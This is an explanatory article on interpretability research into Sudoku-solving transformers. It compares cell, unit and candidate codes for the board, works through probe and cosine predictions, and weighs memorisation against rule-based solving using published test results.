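# Do Sudoku-solving transformers represent the board and its rules internally?

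## Sudoku, transformers and what counts as an internal representation

Sudoku is a number puzzle on a nine-by-nine grid. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. Over the past few years, researchers have trained small transformers on Sudoku alone, and some of them solve most new puzzles. These networks learn from examples, without anyone programming in the rules, so a correct digit doesn't show how the network found it. The network may have stored a great many solution patterns during training, or it may keep an internal record of the board and use something like the rules of the game to derive the next digit.

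Sudoku suits the question because a short program can compute the true state of any board, which lets researchers check what a network's internal numbers encode. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, report that a transformer trained on solving steps keeps a record of the board, organised by which digits each row, column and box already holds. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a different kind of network and could easily read information about the constraints from it, but removing that information did about as much damage as removing something at random. Both results may be right, since the networks differ, but they show that we need to define "represents the board" before asking whether a network does it.

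### The puzzle

A Sudoku starts with some cells already filled with digits, called clues. The solver must put a digit from 1 to 9 in every empty cell so that each row, each column and each of the nine 3×3 boxes holds every digit exactly once. A proper puzzle has one solution. The rows, columns and boxes make 27 groups, which Norvig (2006) calls units in *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle* and Kniazev and Fijalkow call substructures. Every cell belongs to three units and shares a unit with 20 other cells.

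The board below is Norvig's easy example, with 32 clues. The label r5c6 means the cell in row 5, column 6.

```
    c1 c2 c3 | c4 c5 c6 | c7 c8 c9
r1   .  .  3 |  .  2  . |  6  .  .
r2   9  .  . |  3  .  5 |  .  .  1
r3   .  .  1 |  8  .  6 |  4  .  .
    ---------+----------+---------
r4   .  .  8 |  1  .  2 |  9  .  .
r5   7  .  . |  .  .  . |  .  .  8
r6   .  .  6 |  7  .  8 |  2  .  .
    ---------+----------+---------
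r7   .  .  2 |  6  .  9 |  5  .  .
r8   8  .  . |  2  .  3 |  .  .  9
r9   .  .  5 |  .  1  . |  3  .  .
```

The candidates of an empty cell are the digits that do not yet appear in its row, its column or its box:

candidates(r, c) = {1, …, 9} minus (digits in row r ∪ digits in column c ∪ digits in the box of r, c)

The cell r5c6 must be 4, because row 5 already has 7 and 8, column 6 has 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the central box adds 1. A cell like this, with exactly one candidate left, is called a naked single.

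The candidates for r1c6 are 1, 4 and 7, so they don't determine its digit on their own. But row 1 needs a 1. The top left box already has a 1 at r3c3 and the top right box has one at r2c9, which rules out four of the empty cells in the row. Column 4 has a 1 at r4c4, which rules out r1c4, so the 1 must go in r1c6. A digit that fits in just one empty cell of a unit is a hidden single. Finding one takes more work than finding a naked single, because the solver has to compare the candidates of several cells instead of counting those of one.

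Norvig's program finishes this board with these two deductions alone. On a harder board, they left 61 cells undecided, with about 4.6 × 10³⁸ ways to combine the remaining candidates. The program then searches by picking a cell with as few candidates as possible, guessing one of them, and applying the deductions again. If the guess leads to a contradiction, the program undoes it. Because each guess rules out so many candidates in other cells, the program had to look at only 25 possibilities to solve that puzzle.

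The easy board can be solved without guessing, but it can still illustrate a failed guess. Cell r3c5 has the candidates 7 and 9. Suppose the solver tries 9. Cell r1c4, in the same box, had the candidates 4 and 9, so it must now be 4. But r9c4 can also only be 4, and column 4 can't contain two 4s. The solver therefore rejects the 9 and puts 7 in r3c5. This procedure is usually called backtracking.

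### Inside a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. In a language model a token is a word or part of one, while in Kniazev and Fijalkow's network it can stand for the placement of a digit in a cell, such as "4 at r5c6". With 81 cells and nine digits, there are 729 placement tokens, plus a few markers.

The network turns each token into a vector, here a list of 576 numbers. The vector at each position in the sequence is the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers (eight in this network), and every layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write one layer as two additions. With small normalisation steps left out, they are

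x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from them to the stream. Researchers separately analyse where a head reads from and what it writes. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works within one position and has 3,456 neurons per layer in this case. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result. A neuron can therefore act as a detector that stays inactive on most inputs but activates when a particular combination is present.

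After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Since heads and neurons only add to the stream, a researcher can split the final logit of "4 at r5c6" into contributions and see which components raised it. This additive structure also makes directions in the stream a natural place to look for information. If the network adds a certain vector whenever some fact holds, a weighted sum of the stream's 576 numbers will recover that fact. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns such a weighted sum from examples.

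### Two kinds of Sudoku network

A trace-trained model learns from records of a solver program's steps. Kniazev and Fijalkow ran a randomised solver in Norvig's style on 2.7 million puzzles. Each record lists the clues, one token each, then a marker that ends the clues, then the solver's steps. The solver writes down all the naked singles it finds, in random order, and moves on to hidden singles when none are left. When neither deduction applies, it writes a marker for a guess, chooses at random among the cells with the fewest candidates, and tries a digit there. Another marker retracts a failed branch. The transformer learns to predict each token after the clues. To solve a new puzzle, it receives the clues and generates the steps itself, and each placement it makes becomes part of its input.

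In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) had earlier trained a network of the same depth and width on a different kind of trace. Each placement is written as three tokens (row, column, digit), and the solver that produces the traces never guesses, but applies seven strategies that human players use. Only two of these strategies fill a cell. The other five eliminate candidates, and the traces don't record those eliminations. So if the network tracks candidates, it does so without having seen any examples of this in training.

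Neither network receives a picture of the grid. Kniazev and Fijalkow's vocabulary doesn't indicate that "4 at r5c6" and "4 at r5c7" concern the same row, so their network has to learn this from which placements tend to follow which. Shah and colleagues' network receives the same row token in both placements, but it has no token for the box, so it still has to learn which cells make up a box.

The other family consists of whole-grid recurrent models, which take in all 81 cells at once, hold a vector for each, and pass these vectors through the same layers repeatedly. The network can read off a complete grid after every round, and later rounds may correct many mistakes in an early answer. Rodrigues and Kang examined the best-known example, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters and runs for up to 16 rounds. It keeps one set of vectors that it updates often and another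 that it updates less often, and it takes its answer from the second. Such models are trained on puzzles and their solutions, without any solving steps. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) describes a simpler model of this kind, whose attention weights came to follow rows, columns and boxes after training on such pairs alone. The output of models in this family shows no order of placements and no guess to retract. I would not assume that a finding about one family holds for the other without testing it separately.

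### State and rules

The phrase "represents the board and its constraints" covers two things, the state of the board and the rules. The state is which digits are currently in which cells. It changes with every puzzle and every step, so a network that tracks it must do so in its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each input. The rules are the same for every puzzle, so if a network represents them at all, it does so in its weights, the numbers fixed by training. They might be encoded, for example, in which positions an attention head reads from or which combinations of inputs activate a neuron.

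A network could represent the board without representing the rules, or the reverse. For example, it might store every clue correctly and still put a second 7 in row 5. Probes read activations, so they provide evidence about the board state. Evidence about the rules has to come from the network's behaviour or from tracing what its attention heads and neurons do.

The distinction between representing the board and representing the rules is less clear for candidates. It is a fact about the current board that 4 is the only candidate at r5c6, but working this out requires applying the rules to the clues. If a probe recovers this fact, the network may have worked it out, or the probe may have done so from simpler information.

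### The Othello precedent

The methods come from work on another board game, Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, each given only as a list of the squares played. The network never received the rules or a board. On new games, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

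Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the activations. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the same probes on an untrained network. Small nonlinear probes got 1.7% wrong. Next, they altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, and let the network continue. Its predictions now fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 wrong moves per position, compared with 2.68 for predictions made without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that legal play can never produce.

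Nanda and colleagues found that the nonlinear probes were unnecessary. The network predicts moves for both players, and it encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy when trained on the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with about 75% when trained on colours. Adding a single probe direction to the residual stream changed the predicted moves as effectively as the earlier, more complicated edits.

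Tracking the board is harder in Othello than in Sudoku in one respect: Othello discs can change colour after they are placed, whereas a Sudoku board is just the list of placements so far, at least until a wrong guess has to be undone. It would be unsurprising to find the clues somewhere in a Sudoku network's activations, but more interesting if the network gathered them at one position, in a form that later layers use.

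### Three tests

The weakest test is readout, which checks whether a probe can recover the state from the activations. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but a strong enough probe can compute the state rather than just read it. Nanda's informal write-up, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, gives the extreme case of a probe that extracts the list of moves and computes the board from them. Using linear probes reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, and comparison with an untrained network also helps. Even if the probe only reads the state, it may be reading a by-product that no later part of the network uses.

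It is harder to show that the network's output depends on the supposed record. To test this, a researcher edits the record and checks how the output changes. A change alone is weak evidence, because any large enough change to the activations will disturb the output, so edits in random directions make a useful comparison. The evidence is much stronger if the output changes to what the edited board would require, as it did in Othello. In Sudoku, an edit that adds a 4 to column 6 should make the network stop proposing 4 at r5c6 and leave its other proposals mostly unchanged.

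The most demanding test is generality, which requires that the same code be readable, and that the output depend on it, at other points in the solution and on other puzzles. A direction that works only immediately after the clues might be a peculiarity of that position. A code can also fail this test because the researcher chose the wrong labels. In Othello, Nanda trained a linear probe for colour on only one player's moves. It was nearly perfect on those moves, and it worked fairly well on the other player's once he reversed its output. The code was stable, but the meaning of the label "black" changed from move to move.

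### Three hypotheses

A network could solve Sudoku by lookup, storing solutions or fragments of them during training and retrieving whichever fit the clues. It would need to represent only as much of the board as is required to find a match, and it should do badly on puzzles unlike those in training.

Another possibility is a collection of local rules. One group of components might use the clues around r5c6 to predict a 4 there, while a separate group does the same for r1c6, each working directly from the placement tokens. This network could solve puzzles it had never seen. It would contain the rules piecemeal, with no shared record of the board.

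The remaining hypothesis is that the network applies rules to a shared record of the board, which some components write and many others read. In the example board, column 6 has three empty cells, r1c6, r5c6 and r9c6, and 4 is a candidate in all of them. If the network keeps a shared entry for "column 6 contains a 4", switching on that entry should lower the score of 4 in all three cells. If it uses separate local rules instead, an edit that blocks 4 in one cell need not affect the other two.

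Real networks can mix these. Local detectors may well read from a shared record, and a network that computes most placements may still have memorised some common patterns. The Othello network looks like a mixture. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computed all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. This suggests shortcuts that need only part of the board, and some researchers have since argued that the network consists largely of local rules. But editing the board record late in the game still changed the predicted moves as it should, with an average of 0.11 errors.

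## What the rules predict about the shape of an internal code

A network that keeps a shared record of the board could organise that record by cells, by candidates or by units. Because the rules of Sudoku closely link these three, we can work out what a probe should find under each before running one.

The calculations assume the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores each fact as a direction in its activations. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the activation vector h as

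h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Each z is the value of one feature, here 1 if a particular fact about the board holds and 0 if it doesn't. The matching a is the vector that stores that feature. To read feature i, a linear probe takes the inner product of h with a probe vector bᵢ. If the storage vectors all have length 1 and are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), the probe can use aᵢ as bᵢ, because the other terms are zero. Choosing a code then means choosing which facts get a vector.

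### Three codes

A cell code has one direction for each placement of a digit in a cell, such as "r4c4 holds a 1", which makes 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 directions. *A Warm Restart Strategy for Solving Sudoku by Sparse Optimization Methods* (Tang, Wu and Zhu, 2015) uses the same format to turn a puzzle into a system of linear equations in 729 variables, each 0 or 1. A cell code is also the closest analogue of the Othello network's record, which has an entry for every square.

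An independent-candidate code has one direction for each pair of cell and candidate, such as "r1c6 could still be a 7", which also makes 729 directions, all unrelated to one another. It resembles the pencil marks that many people write in empty cells. *Deducibility in Sudoku* (Mašulović, 2026) builds a formal logic from the negations of the same facts. Its basic propositions have the form "this cell cannot contain d", and a solution counts as deduced once the solver has excluded all but one digit in every cell.

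A unit code has one direction for each combination of unit and digit, which makes 27 × 9 = 243 directions. The direction for "column 6 contains a 3" doesn't indicate where in the column the 3 is.

On Norvig's easy board, the 32 clues activate 32 entries of a cell code and 96 entries of a unit code, since each clue belongs to three units. The 49 empty cells have 159 candidates in total, so an independent-candidate code would start with 159 active entries.

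### Fitting 729 directions into 576 dimensions

Kniazev and Fijalkow's residual stream has 576 dimensions, a width they took from the network trained in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos, 2025). Guha (2026) points out in *Representational Capacity* that orthogonal directions need at least as many dimensions as there are directions. The 576 dimensions are therefore more than enough for a unit code with orthogonal directions, but some directions in a 729-entry code must overlap.

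A network can still represent features that overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions when few features are active at a time. The features then interfere with each other, meaning that a probe for one also picks up a little of the others.

We can roughly estimate the interference by assuming that the directions are random. The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for the same direction and 0 for orthogonal ones. Two random directions in 576 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√576, or ±0.04. With 32 active entries, the interference adds up to a typical error of √32/24 ≈ 0.24, against a signal of 1. With 159 active entries, the error is about 0.53, and a probe with its threshold halfway between 0 and 1 would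 often be wrong. Training can find better directions than random ones, so this doesn't rule out an independent-candidate code, but it suggests that such a code would need many dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove the general version: the number of dimensions linear probes need to read every feature reliably grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, but roughly with the square of the number active at once.

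The unit code has 27 entries for each digit, or 243 in total, but it spans at most 189 dimensions because some entries depend on others. Three boxes side by side form a band. Each 1 in a band lies in one of its three rows and one of its three boxes, and no row or box can hold two 1s, so the number of rows with a 1 equals the number of boxes with a 1. The same holds for columns and boxes in a stack, which is three boxes one above another. The three bands and three stacks give six such equations per digit, so only 21 of the 27 entries can vary independently, or 189 over nine digits.

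There is some evidence that transformers learn a compact code even when they have room for a larger one. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained networks on sequences produced by five parallel hidden processes. Tracking the joint state of all five takes 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The activations came to occupy about 10, and the results were similar in a larger network whose 480 dimensions could have held the joint version. Those processes were independent, though, whereas Sudoku's rows, columns and boxes overlap in every cell, so I'd take this only as a reason to expect a compact code. A count of dimensions would also be harder to interpret in a Sudoku network, because the same activations have to represent the next move and the state of the search.

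### Reading candidates from a unit code

A unit code has no entries for candidates, but a linear probe can still read them from it. Take a digit d and an empty cell. Let R be 1 if the cell's row already contains d and 0 if it doesn't, and define C and B in the same way for its column and box. Then

d is a candidate exactly when R + C + B = 0

The sum can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so a threshold at ½ separates candidates from everything else. In terms of directions, write v(u, d) for the vector that stores "unit u contains d". The probe vector

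w = −[v(row, d) + v(column, d) + v(box, d)]

with ½ added to the result, gives a score of ½ − (R + C + B). The score is positive for candidates and negative for all other digits.

For r5c6 on the example board, only the digit 4 has a positive score. It appears in none of the cell's three units and scores ½. The digit 1 appears only in the central box and scores −½, 7 appears in the row and the box and scores −3/2, and 8 appears in all three units and scores −5/2.

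Recognising a naked single, a cell with only one candidate left, takes a further, nonlinear step. Eight different digits must be blocked, and a plain sum can't count different digits because it counts a digit again in each unit where it appears. Seven digits that each appear in all three of the cell's units contribute 21 to the sum and leave two candidates, while eight digits that each appear in one unit contribute only 8 and leave one.

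### What a unit code loses

Placing the digit d in r1c1 and r2c4 switches on its entries for rows 1 and 2, columns 1 and 4, and the top left and top middle boxes. Placing it in r1c4 and r2c1 instead switches on the same entries. All 27 entries for d are then identical on the two boards, so no probe of any kind can distinguish them from a unit code alone.

On Norvig's board, moving the 1s at r4c4 and r9c5 to the empty cells r4c5 and r9c4 would leave every entry in the unit code unchanged. A probe for the digit in r4c4 can narrow it to 1, 2 and 8, the only digits present in all three of the cell's units. If the model uses a unit code, then, probes for cell contents should do clearly better than chance but still make mistakes. Kniazev and Fijalkow also point out that candidates follow from the state of the units, while placed digits don't.

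The two versions of the board also differ in which cells are empty. A unit code alone would not show whether r4c5 was still empty, so to solve puzzles the network would also need a record of the filled cells or a way to attend to the earlier placements. One extra direction per cell would be enough for that record, and the total of 243 + 81 = 324 directions would still fit into 576 dimensions.

Even this larger code can't reconstruct every board, but the information it loses doesn't affect the candidates for the empty cells. Suppose d is in r1c1 and r2c4, and another digit e is in r1c4 and r2c1. Swapping d and e leaves the same cells filled and the same digits in each unit, so every empty cell keeps the same candidates. The missing information matters only if the network later has to undo one of those placements, and in a trace-trained model the placement tokens remain in the sequence.

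Human solvers use this exchange. If the four cells are empty at the start and a solution fills them with d and e in this pattern, swapping the two digits gives a second solution, which a proper puzzle can't have. Shah and colleagues' solver applies this reasoning in a strategy called Unique Rectangle. When three cells of such a rectangle have the same two candidates and the fourth has at least one of them, the solver removes both from the fourth.

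### Unit probes succeed under all three codes

It is tempting to train 243 probes on questions like "does row 4 contain a 1?", see them succeed, and conclude that the network has a unit code. The conclusion doesn't follow. Write x(r, c, d) for the cell-code entry that is 1 when the cell in row r and column c holds d. A legal board has at most one d in any row, so

"row r contains d" = x(r, 1, d) + x(r, 2, d) + … + x(r, 9, d)

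Tang and colleagues express the rule for a completed row by setting these same nine-term sums to 1. A linear probe can likewise add the nine directions for a row, column or box. A cell code therefore supports perfect unit probes, and also perfect candidate probes, because R + C + B is the total of three such sums.

An independent-candidate code also passes, provided the puzzle can still be solved, because a threshold on a sum of candidate entries shows whether a unit already has a given digit. If row r has a d, none of its empty cells has d as a candidate. If it lacks a d, the cell where d belongs in the solution must be empty and have d as a candidate. So the row's nine candidate entries for d sum to zero exactly when d is present.

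Probes for cell contents are more informative, since they should be perfect with a cell code but not with a unit code. However, the evidence for a unit code would then be a probe's failure, and a probe can fail for other reasons, such as too little training data. A better test would have each code predict a particular positive result.

### The angle between two candidate directions

We can train a probe for "4 is a candidate" at each of two cells and measure the cosine between the two probes' directions. We assume for now that the features of each code are orthogonal and that each probe gives equal weight to everything that could exclude the digit.

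Take r5c6 and r4c1, which lie in the same band but share no row, column or box. Under a unit code, leaving out the minus sign that both have in common, the two directions for 4 are

r5c6: v(row 5, 4) + v(column 6, 4) + v(central box, 4)

r4c1: v(row 4, 4) + v(column 1, 4) + v(middle left box, 4)

No term appears in both, so the inner product is 0 and so is the cosine.

Under a cell code, the direction for r5c6 is the sum of 21 terms, one for each cell where a 4 would exclude a 4 from r5c6. These cells are r5c6 itself and the 20 that Norvig calls its peers. The direction for r4c1 also has 21 terms, and the two directions share six. A 4 in r5c1, r5c2 or r5c3 excludes a 4 from r5c6 through the row and from r4c1 through the box. A 4 in r4c4, r4c5 or r4c6 excludes a 4 from r5c6 through the box and from r4c1 through the row. Each direction has length √21, so the cosine between them is 6/(√21 ×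 √21) = 6/21, or about 0.29.

The two codes differ here because they record a single placement differently. A cell code records a 4 at r5c1 as one fact, which both candidate probes have to use. A unit code records it as three separate entries, and the two probes read different ones. An independent-candidate code gives 0 by definition.

The same counting works for other pairs. Two different cells can share at most two units, a box together with either a row or a column. The table gives the results for one cell paired with the 80 others.

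| Relation to the first cell | Number of cells | Unit code | Cell code (21 cells) | Cell code (20 peers only) | Independent-candidate code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shared units | 4 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 15/21 ≈ 0.71 | 13/20 = 0.65 | 0 |
| One shared unit | 16 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 9/21 ≈ 0.43 | 7/20 = 0.35 | 0 |
| Same band or stack, no shared unit | 24 | 0 | 6/21 ≈ 0.29 | 6/20 = 0.30 | 0 |
| Neither | 36 | 0 | 2/21 ≈ 0.10 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 0 |

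The column for 20 peers matters because Kniazev and Fijalkow's candidate probes concern empty cells. If a cell is always empty in the relevant examples, its own entry carries no information, so including it wouldn't improve a probe. Without that entry, the cell code predicts 0.65 and 0.35 for pairs that share units, practically the same as the unit code. A match on those pairs would therefore be evidence against independent candidates but wouldn't distinguish the cell code from the unit code. Distinguishing them requires pairs formed with the 24 cells in the same band or stack.

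### What the cosine test assumes

A probe doesn't need equal weights, though they are a natural guess because the rules treat rows, columns and boxes alike. A score of ½ − (R + C + 2B) would identify the candidates just as well. It would raise the cosine for two cells that share only a box from 1/3 to 2/3 and lower it to 1/6 for two that share only a row, so comparing cosines across unit types would reveal the unequal weights. The prediction for cells that share no unit depends less on the weights. Under a unit code, their cosine is 0 whatever the weights, because the probes have no terms in common. Under a cell code, it is positive as long as every excluding cell has a positive weight. For example, if a probe counts a cell once for every unit through which it excludes the digit, r5c6 and r4c1 have a cosine of 8/41, or about 0.20.

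A cell code differs from a unit code only if its cell directions are close to orthogonal, or at least don't reduce to sums of unit directions. Suppose that for each placement the network adds the sum of three vectors, one for the digit in that row, one for the digit in that column and one for the digit in that box. Every pair of cell and digit then has its own vector, as in a cell code, but these vectors overlap heavily, and adding them up over all the placements gives exactly the unit code. Some designers supply part of this structure by hand. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) describes a Sudoku network that receives learned vectors for each cell's row, column and box.

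Networks don't always keep unrelated vectors orthogonal. Guha measured the cosines between token vectors in dozens of open language models and found two groups of models. In one, the cosines cluster tightly around zero. In the other, mostly models with fewer dimensions, the average cosine is typically between 0.1 and 0.9.

Probe directions can also differ from the directions that store the information. A probe vector reads its feature cleanly only if it is nearly orthogonal to the storage vectors of the other features, but it needn't be orthogonal to their probe vectors. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which every feature remains readable even though all the probe vectors point in almost one direction and all the storage vectors in almost another. They add one common vector to all the probe vectors and a different one to all the storage vectors. They also prove that this clustering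 disappears when both sets of vectors have lengths close to 1.

If a common vector of this kind had length L and were orthogonal to the unit directions, it would change the unit code's cosine for two cells with s shared units from s/3 to (s + L²)/(3 + L²). This would raise the cosine for every pair in the Sudoku test, including a cell's pairs with the 36 cells outside its band and stack. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured near-zero cosines for those pairs in the middle layers, which suggests that any such vector there is small. Some other distortions could change the cosines in ways that are harder to detect.

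## Performance on unseen puzzles and the case for memorisation

The simplest evidence about how a network solves Sudoku is its score on new puzzles, which researchers can measure without access to its activations. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested their network on 150,000 puzzles held out of training. It filled 98.4% of cells correctly and solved 97.5% of the puzzles completely. These results are strong evidence that the network doesn't just look up stored solutions. They are much weaker evidence about whether it keeps a shared record of the board, because a large enough collection of local rules could give the same answers.

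### Counting the grids

There are about 6.67 × 10²¹ ways to fill an empty Sudoku grid. Kniazev and Fijalkow's 2.7 million training puzzles come from a public collection, which Giannoulis and colleagues describe as uniformly sampled. The chance that a new puzzle has the same solution as any of the training puzzles is therefore about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Even among 150,000 test puzzles, an accidental match is practically impossible.

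A more flexible lookup might also recognise transformed versions of stored solutions. Relabelling the digits turns any valid grid into another valid one, as does swapping rows within a band, swapping whole bands, doing the same with columns and stacks, or reflecting the grid across its diagonal. Together these changes give 9! × 1,296 × 1,296 × 2 versions of a typical grid, or about 1.2 × 10¹². Valid grids therefore fall into about 5.5 billion families of equivalent grids, and 2.7 million training puzzles cover at most one family in 2,000. A network that stored every training solution and recognised all its equivalents would solve about 75 of the 150,000 test puzzles, whereas Kniazev and Fijalkow's network solved about 146,000.

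### Could the network store its training set?

To memorise its 2.7 million training solutions, the network would need to store about 196 million bits, because identifying one completed grid takes log₂(6.67 × 10²¹) ≈ 72.5 bits.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much transformers can store by training GPT-style models on random strings. These strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Kniazev and Fijalkow's network has the same dimensions as Giannoulis and colleagues', which has 42 million parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network of that size could store about 151 million bits, enough for 2.1 million solutions.

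The comparison is rough, and some corrections make storage more plausible. Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. Storing the puzzles without their order would also save about 20 bits per puzzle, which brings the total down to 142 million bits, just within the limit.

Other corrections go the opposite way and are probably larger. The figure of 72.5 bits assumes a perfect code that assigns numbers only to legal grids, so a network would need something like the rules to use it. Storing 50 empty cells digit by digit would take 158 bits per puzzle, or 428 million bits in total. Networks also need repeated exposure to data to store it. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites measurements by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that transformers stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures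 to each fact but only 1 bit after 100. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained their network on each puzzle six times.

The argument is weaker for the earlier network that Shah and colleagues trained. Storing its 1.8 million training solutions would take about 130 million bits, which is within Morris and colleagues' estimate of what 42 million parameters can hold. The network was also trained on each puzzle about 140 times. By Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements, though, that much repetition would still let it store only about a third of the solutions.

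The test score of Kniazev and Fijalkow's network limits how much memorisation could be raising its accuracy on training puzzles, whatever the network's capacity. A stored solution helps only on the puzzle it belongs to, so memorisation should make accuracy higher on training puzzles than on new ones. The network solves 97.5% of new puzzles, so that gap can be at most 2.5 percentage points. Morris and colleagues made the same comparison for text. With enough training data, their models completed training passages no more often than new ones, so the researchers attributed these completions to generalisation.

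### From fragments to rules

None of this rules out memorising parts of grids, which repeat even though whole grids almost never do. A row can hold the nine digits in 362,880 orders, so each possible order of row 1 occurs about seven times among 2.7 million solutions. The network could have memorised complete rows, but that wouldn't help much. On Norvig's easy board, the only clues in row 5 are a 7 and an 8, and 5,040 rows fit them.

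A more useful fragment would describe a cell's surroundings. For r5c6 to be a naked single, each of eight digits must already appear in its row, column or box, or in more than one of these, which gives seven possibilities per digit. With nine choices for the remaining digit, there are up to 9 × 7⁸ ≈ 52 million such patterns for this one cell. A network couldn't store them all separately, and most would occur rarely or never in training.

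The smallest useful fragments are pairs of placements that can't both be right, such as 4 at r5c6 and 4 at r1c6. Each of the 81 cells shares a unit with 20 others, so there are 81 × 20 / 2 = 810 such pairs per digit, or 7,290 in total. A network could easily store 7,290 facts and combine them to find naked singles on boards it wasn't trained on. Fragments this small are the same thing as a collection of local rules, because together they list the rules of Sudoku case by case.

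### What the order of the steps reveals

Researchers can learn more from a model's behaviour by changing its training data and seeing which abilities change. Shah and colleagues trained the same architecture to fill in the cells in three orders: from the top left to the bottom right, at random, and in the order used by their solver, which tries its easier strategies first.

| Order of cells in training | Cells correct | Puzzles solved | Cells correct when told which cell to fill |
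|---|---|---|---|
| Top left to bottom right | 58.64% | 7.2% | not tested |
| Random | about 52% | about 1% | 54.57% |
| Solver's order | 94.23% | 87.18% | 99.02% |

The order in which cells are filled matters much more to a network that works out each digit than to one that retrieves whole solutions, which could write them out in any order. With a fixed order starting at the top left, the digit in the first empty cell may follow only from a long chain of deductions elsewhere on the board, and the network must complete that chain in a single pass through its layers. In the solver's order, each placement needs fewer deductions and becomes part of the input for the next.

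For the last column, Shah and colleagues ran the solver at every step, gave the network the row and column of the next cell, and let it supply only the digit. With this help, the network trained in the solver's order was almost always right, so most of its mistakes without it came from choosing a cell too early. They show boards where its first error was in a difficult cell while an easy one was still open.

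The same help barely improved the network trained in random order, which apparently hadn't learned even the simple deductions reliably. Shah and colleagues suggest that constant training on cells that were too hard may have interfered with learning the easier strategies.

Two other results fit step-by-step computation. The network trained in the solver's order solved nearly all the puzzles with low difficulty ratings but only about half of those rated between 3 and 3.5. A puzzle's rating is the average number of guesses that a separate program needed to solve it, and it isn't obvious why a lookup would do worse on puzzles that need more guesses. Accuracy also rose from 87.18% to 94.21% with beam search, which here kept five partial solutions at a time and output the most probable one. The network's probabilities therefore often favoured the right solution even when its first choice at some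 step was wrong.

Shah and colleagues also found that the network missed more of the easy cells when the box determined the digit than when the row or column did, though they give no figure. They suspect this is because the input format has no token for the box. Kniazev and Fijalkow's tokens don't specify the row, column or box, so if the format is responsible, their network should do no worse with boxes than with rows or columns.

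### Puzzles that never repeat

Giannoulis and colleagues trained their network on a continuous stream of generated puzzles, using each one only once. Their generator picks a completed grid at random and removes digits in random order, skipping any whose removal would allow a second solution. After training, the network solved 98.9% of 100,000 newly generated puzzles, so repetition of whole puzzles can't explain its accuracy.

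The network did equally well on the public collection and solved 99.4% of an older benchmark whose puzzles have between 17 and 34 clues. Giannoulis and colleagues also tested how completely it applied the simple rules. They counted a board as a failure if the network left blank or wrongly filled even one cell that naked and hidden singles could determine. The network's score was close to perfect.

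Giannoulis and colleagues then trained a version that may make only one guess per attempt. If the simple rules don't finish the puzzle after that guess, the network starts again. This version solved 99.8% of random puzzles, so almost every such puzzle has at least one placement that lets the simple rules finish it. They call this placement a backdoor.

Finding a backdoor is harder than finding a correct digit, because many correct digits don't let the simple rules finish the puzzle. Giannoulis and colleagues calculated that a procedure that knew the solution and filled in a randomly chosen empty cell would need a median of 2.3 attempts to find a backdoor. The network needed 1.5, without knowing the solution. Nothing in the simple rules identifies a backdoor in advance, so the network must have learned other regularities that predict one. These could include memorised patterns of clues.

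Shah and colleagues' network also solved puzzles that its training solver can't, but with less success. When Giannoulis and colleagues tested it on the full public collection of 3 million puzzles, it solved 67.16%. Only 1.9 million of those puzzles can be solved with the seven strategies in its training data. If it solved 87.18% of these, it must also have solved about a third of the rest, on which the training solver gets stuck. It presumably filled in some digits that it couldn't deduce and was sometimes right.

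### A network that fails with one blank cell

The results so far come from trace-trained models. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a whole-grid recurrent model. Its training set has only 1,000 very hard puzzles and transformed copies of them. Storing 1,000 solutions takes about 72,500 bits, so a network with 27 million parameters had ample room to memorise them. It still solved 55.0% of the unseen puzzles in the same collection, Sudoku-Extreme, which a lookup of 1,000 solutions couldn't do.

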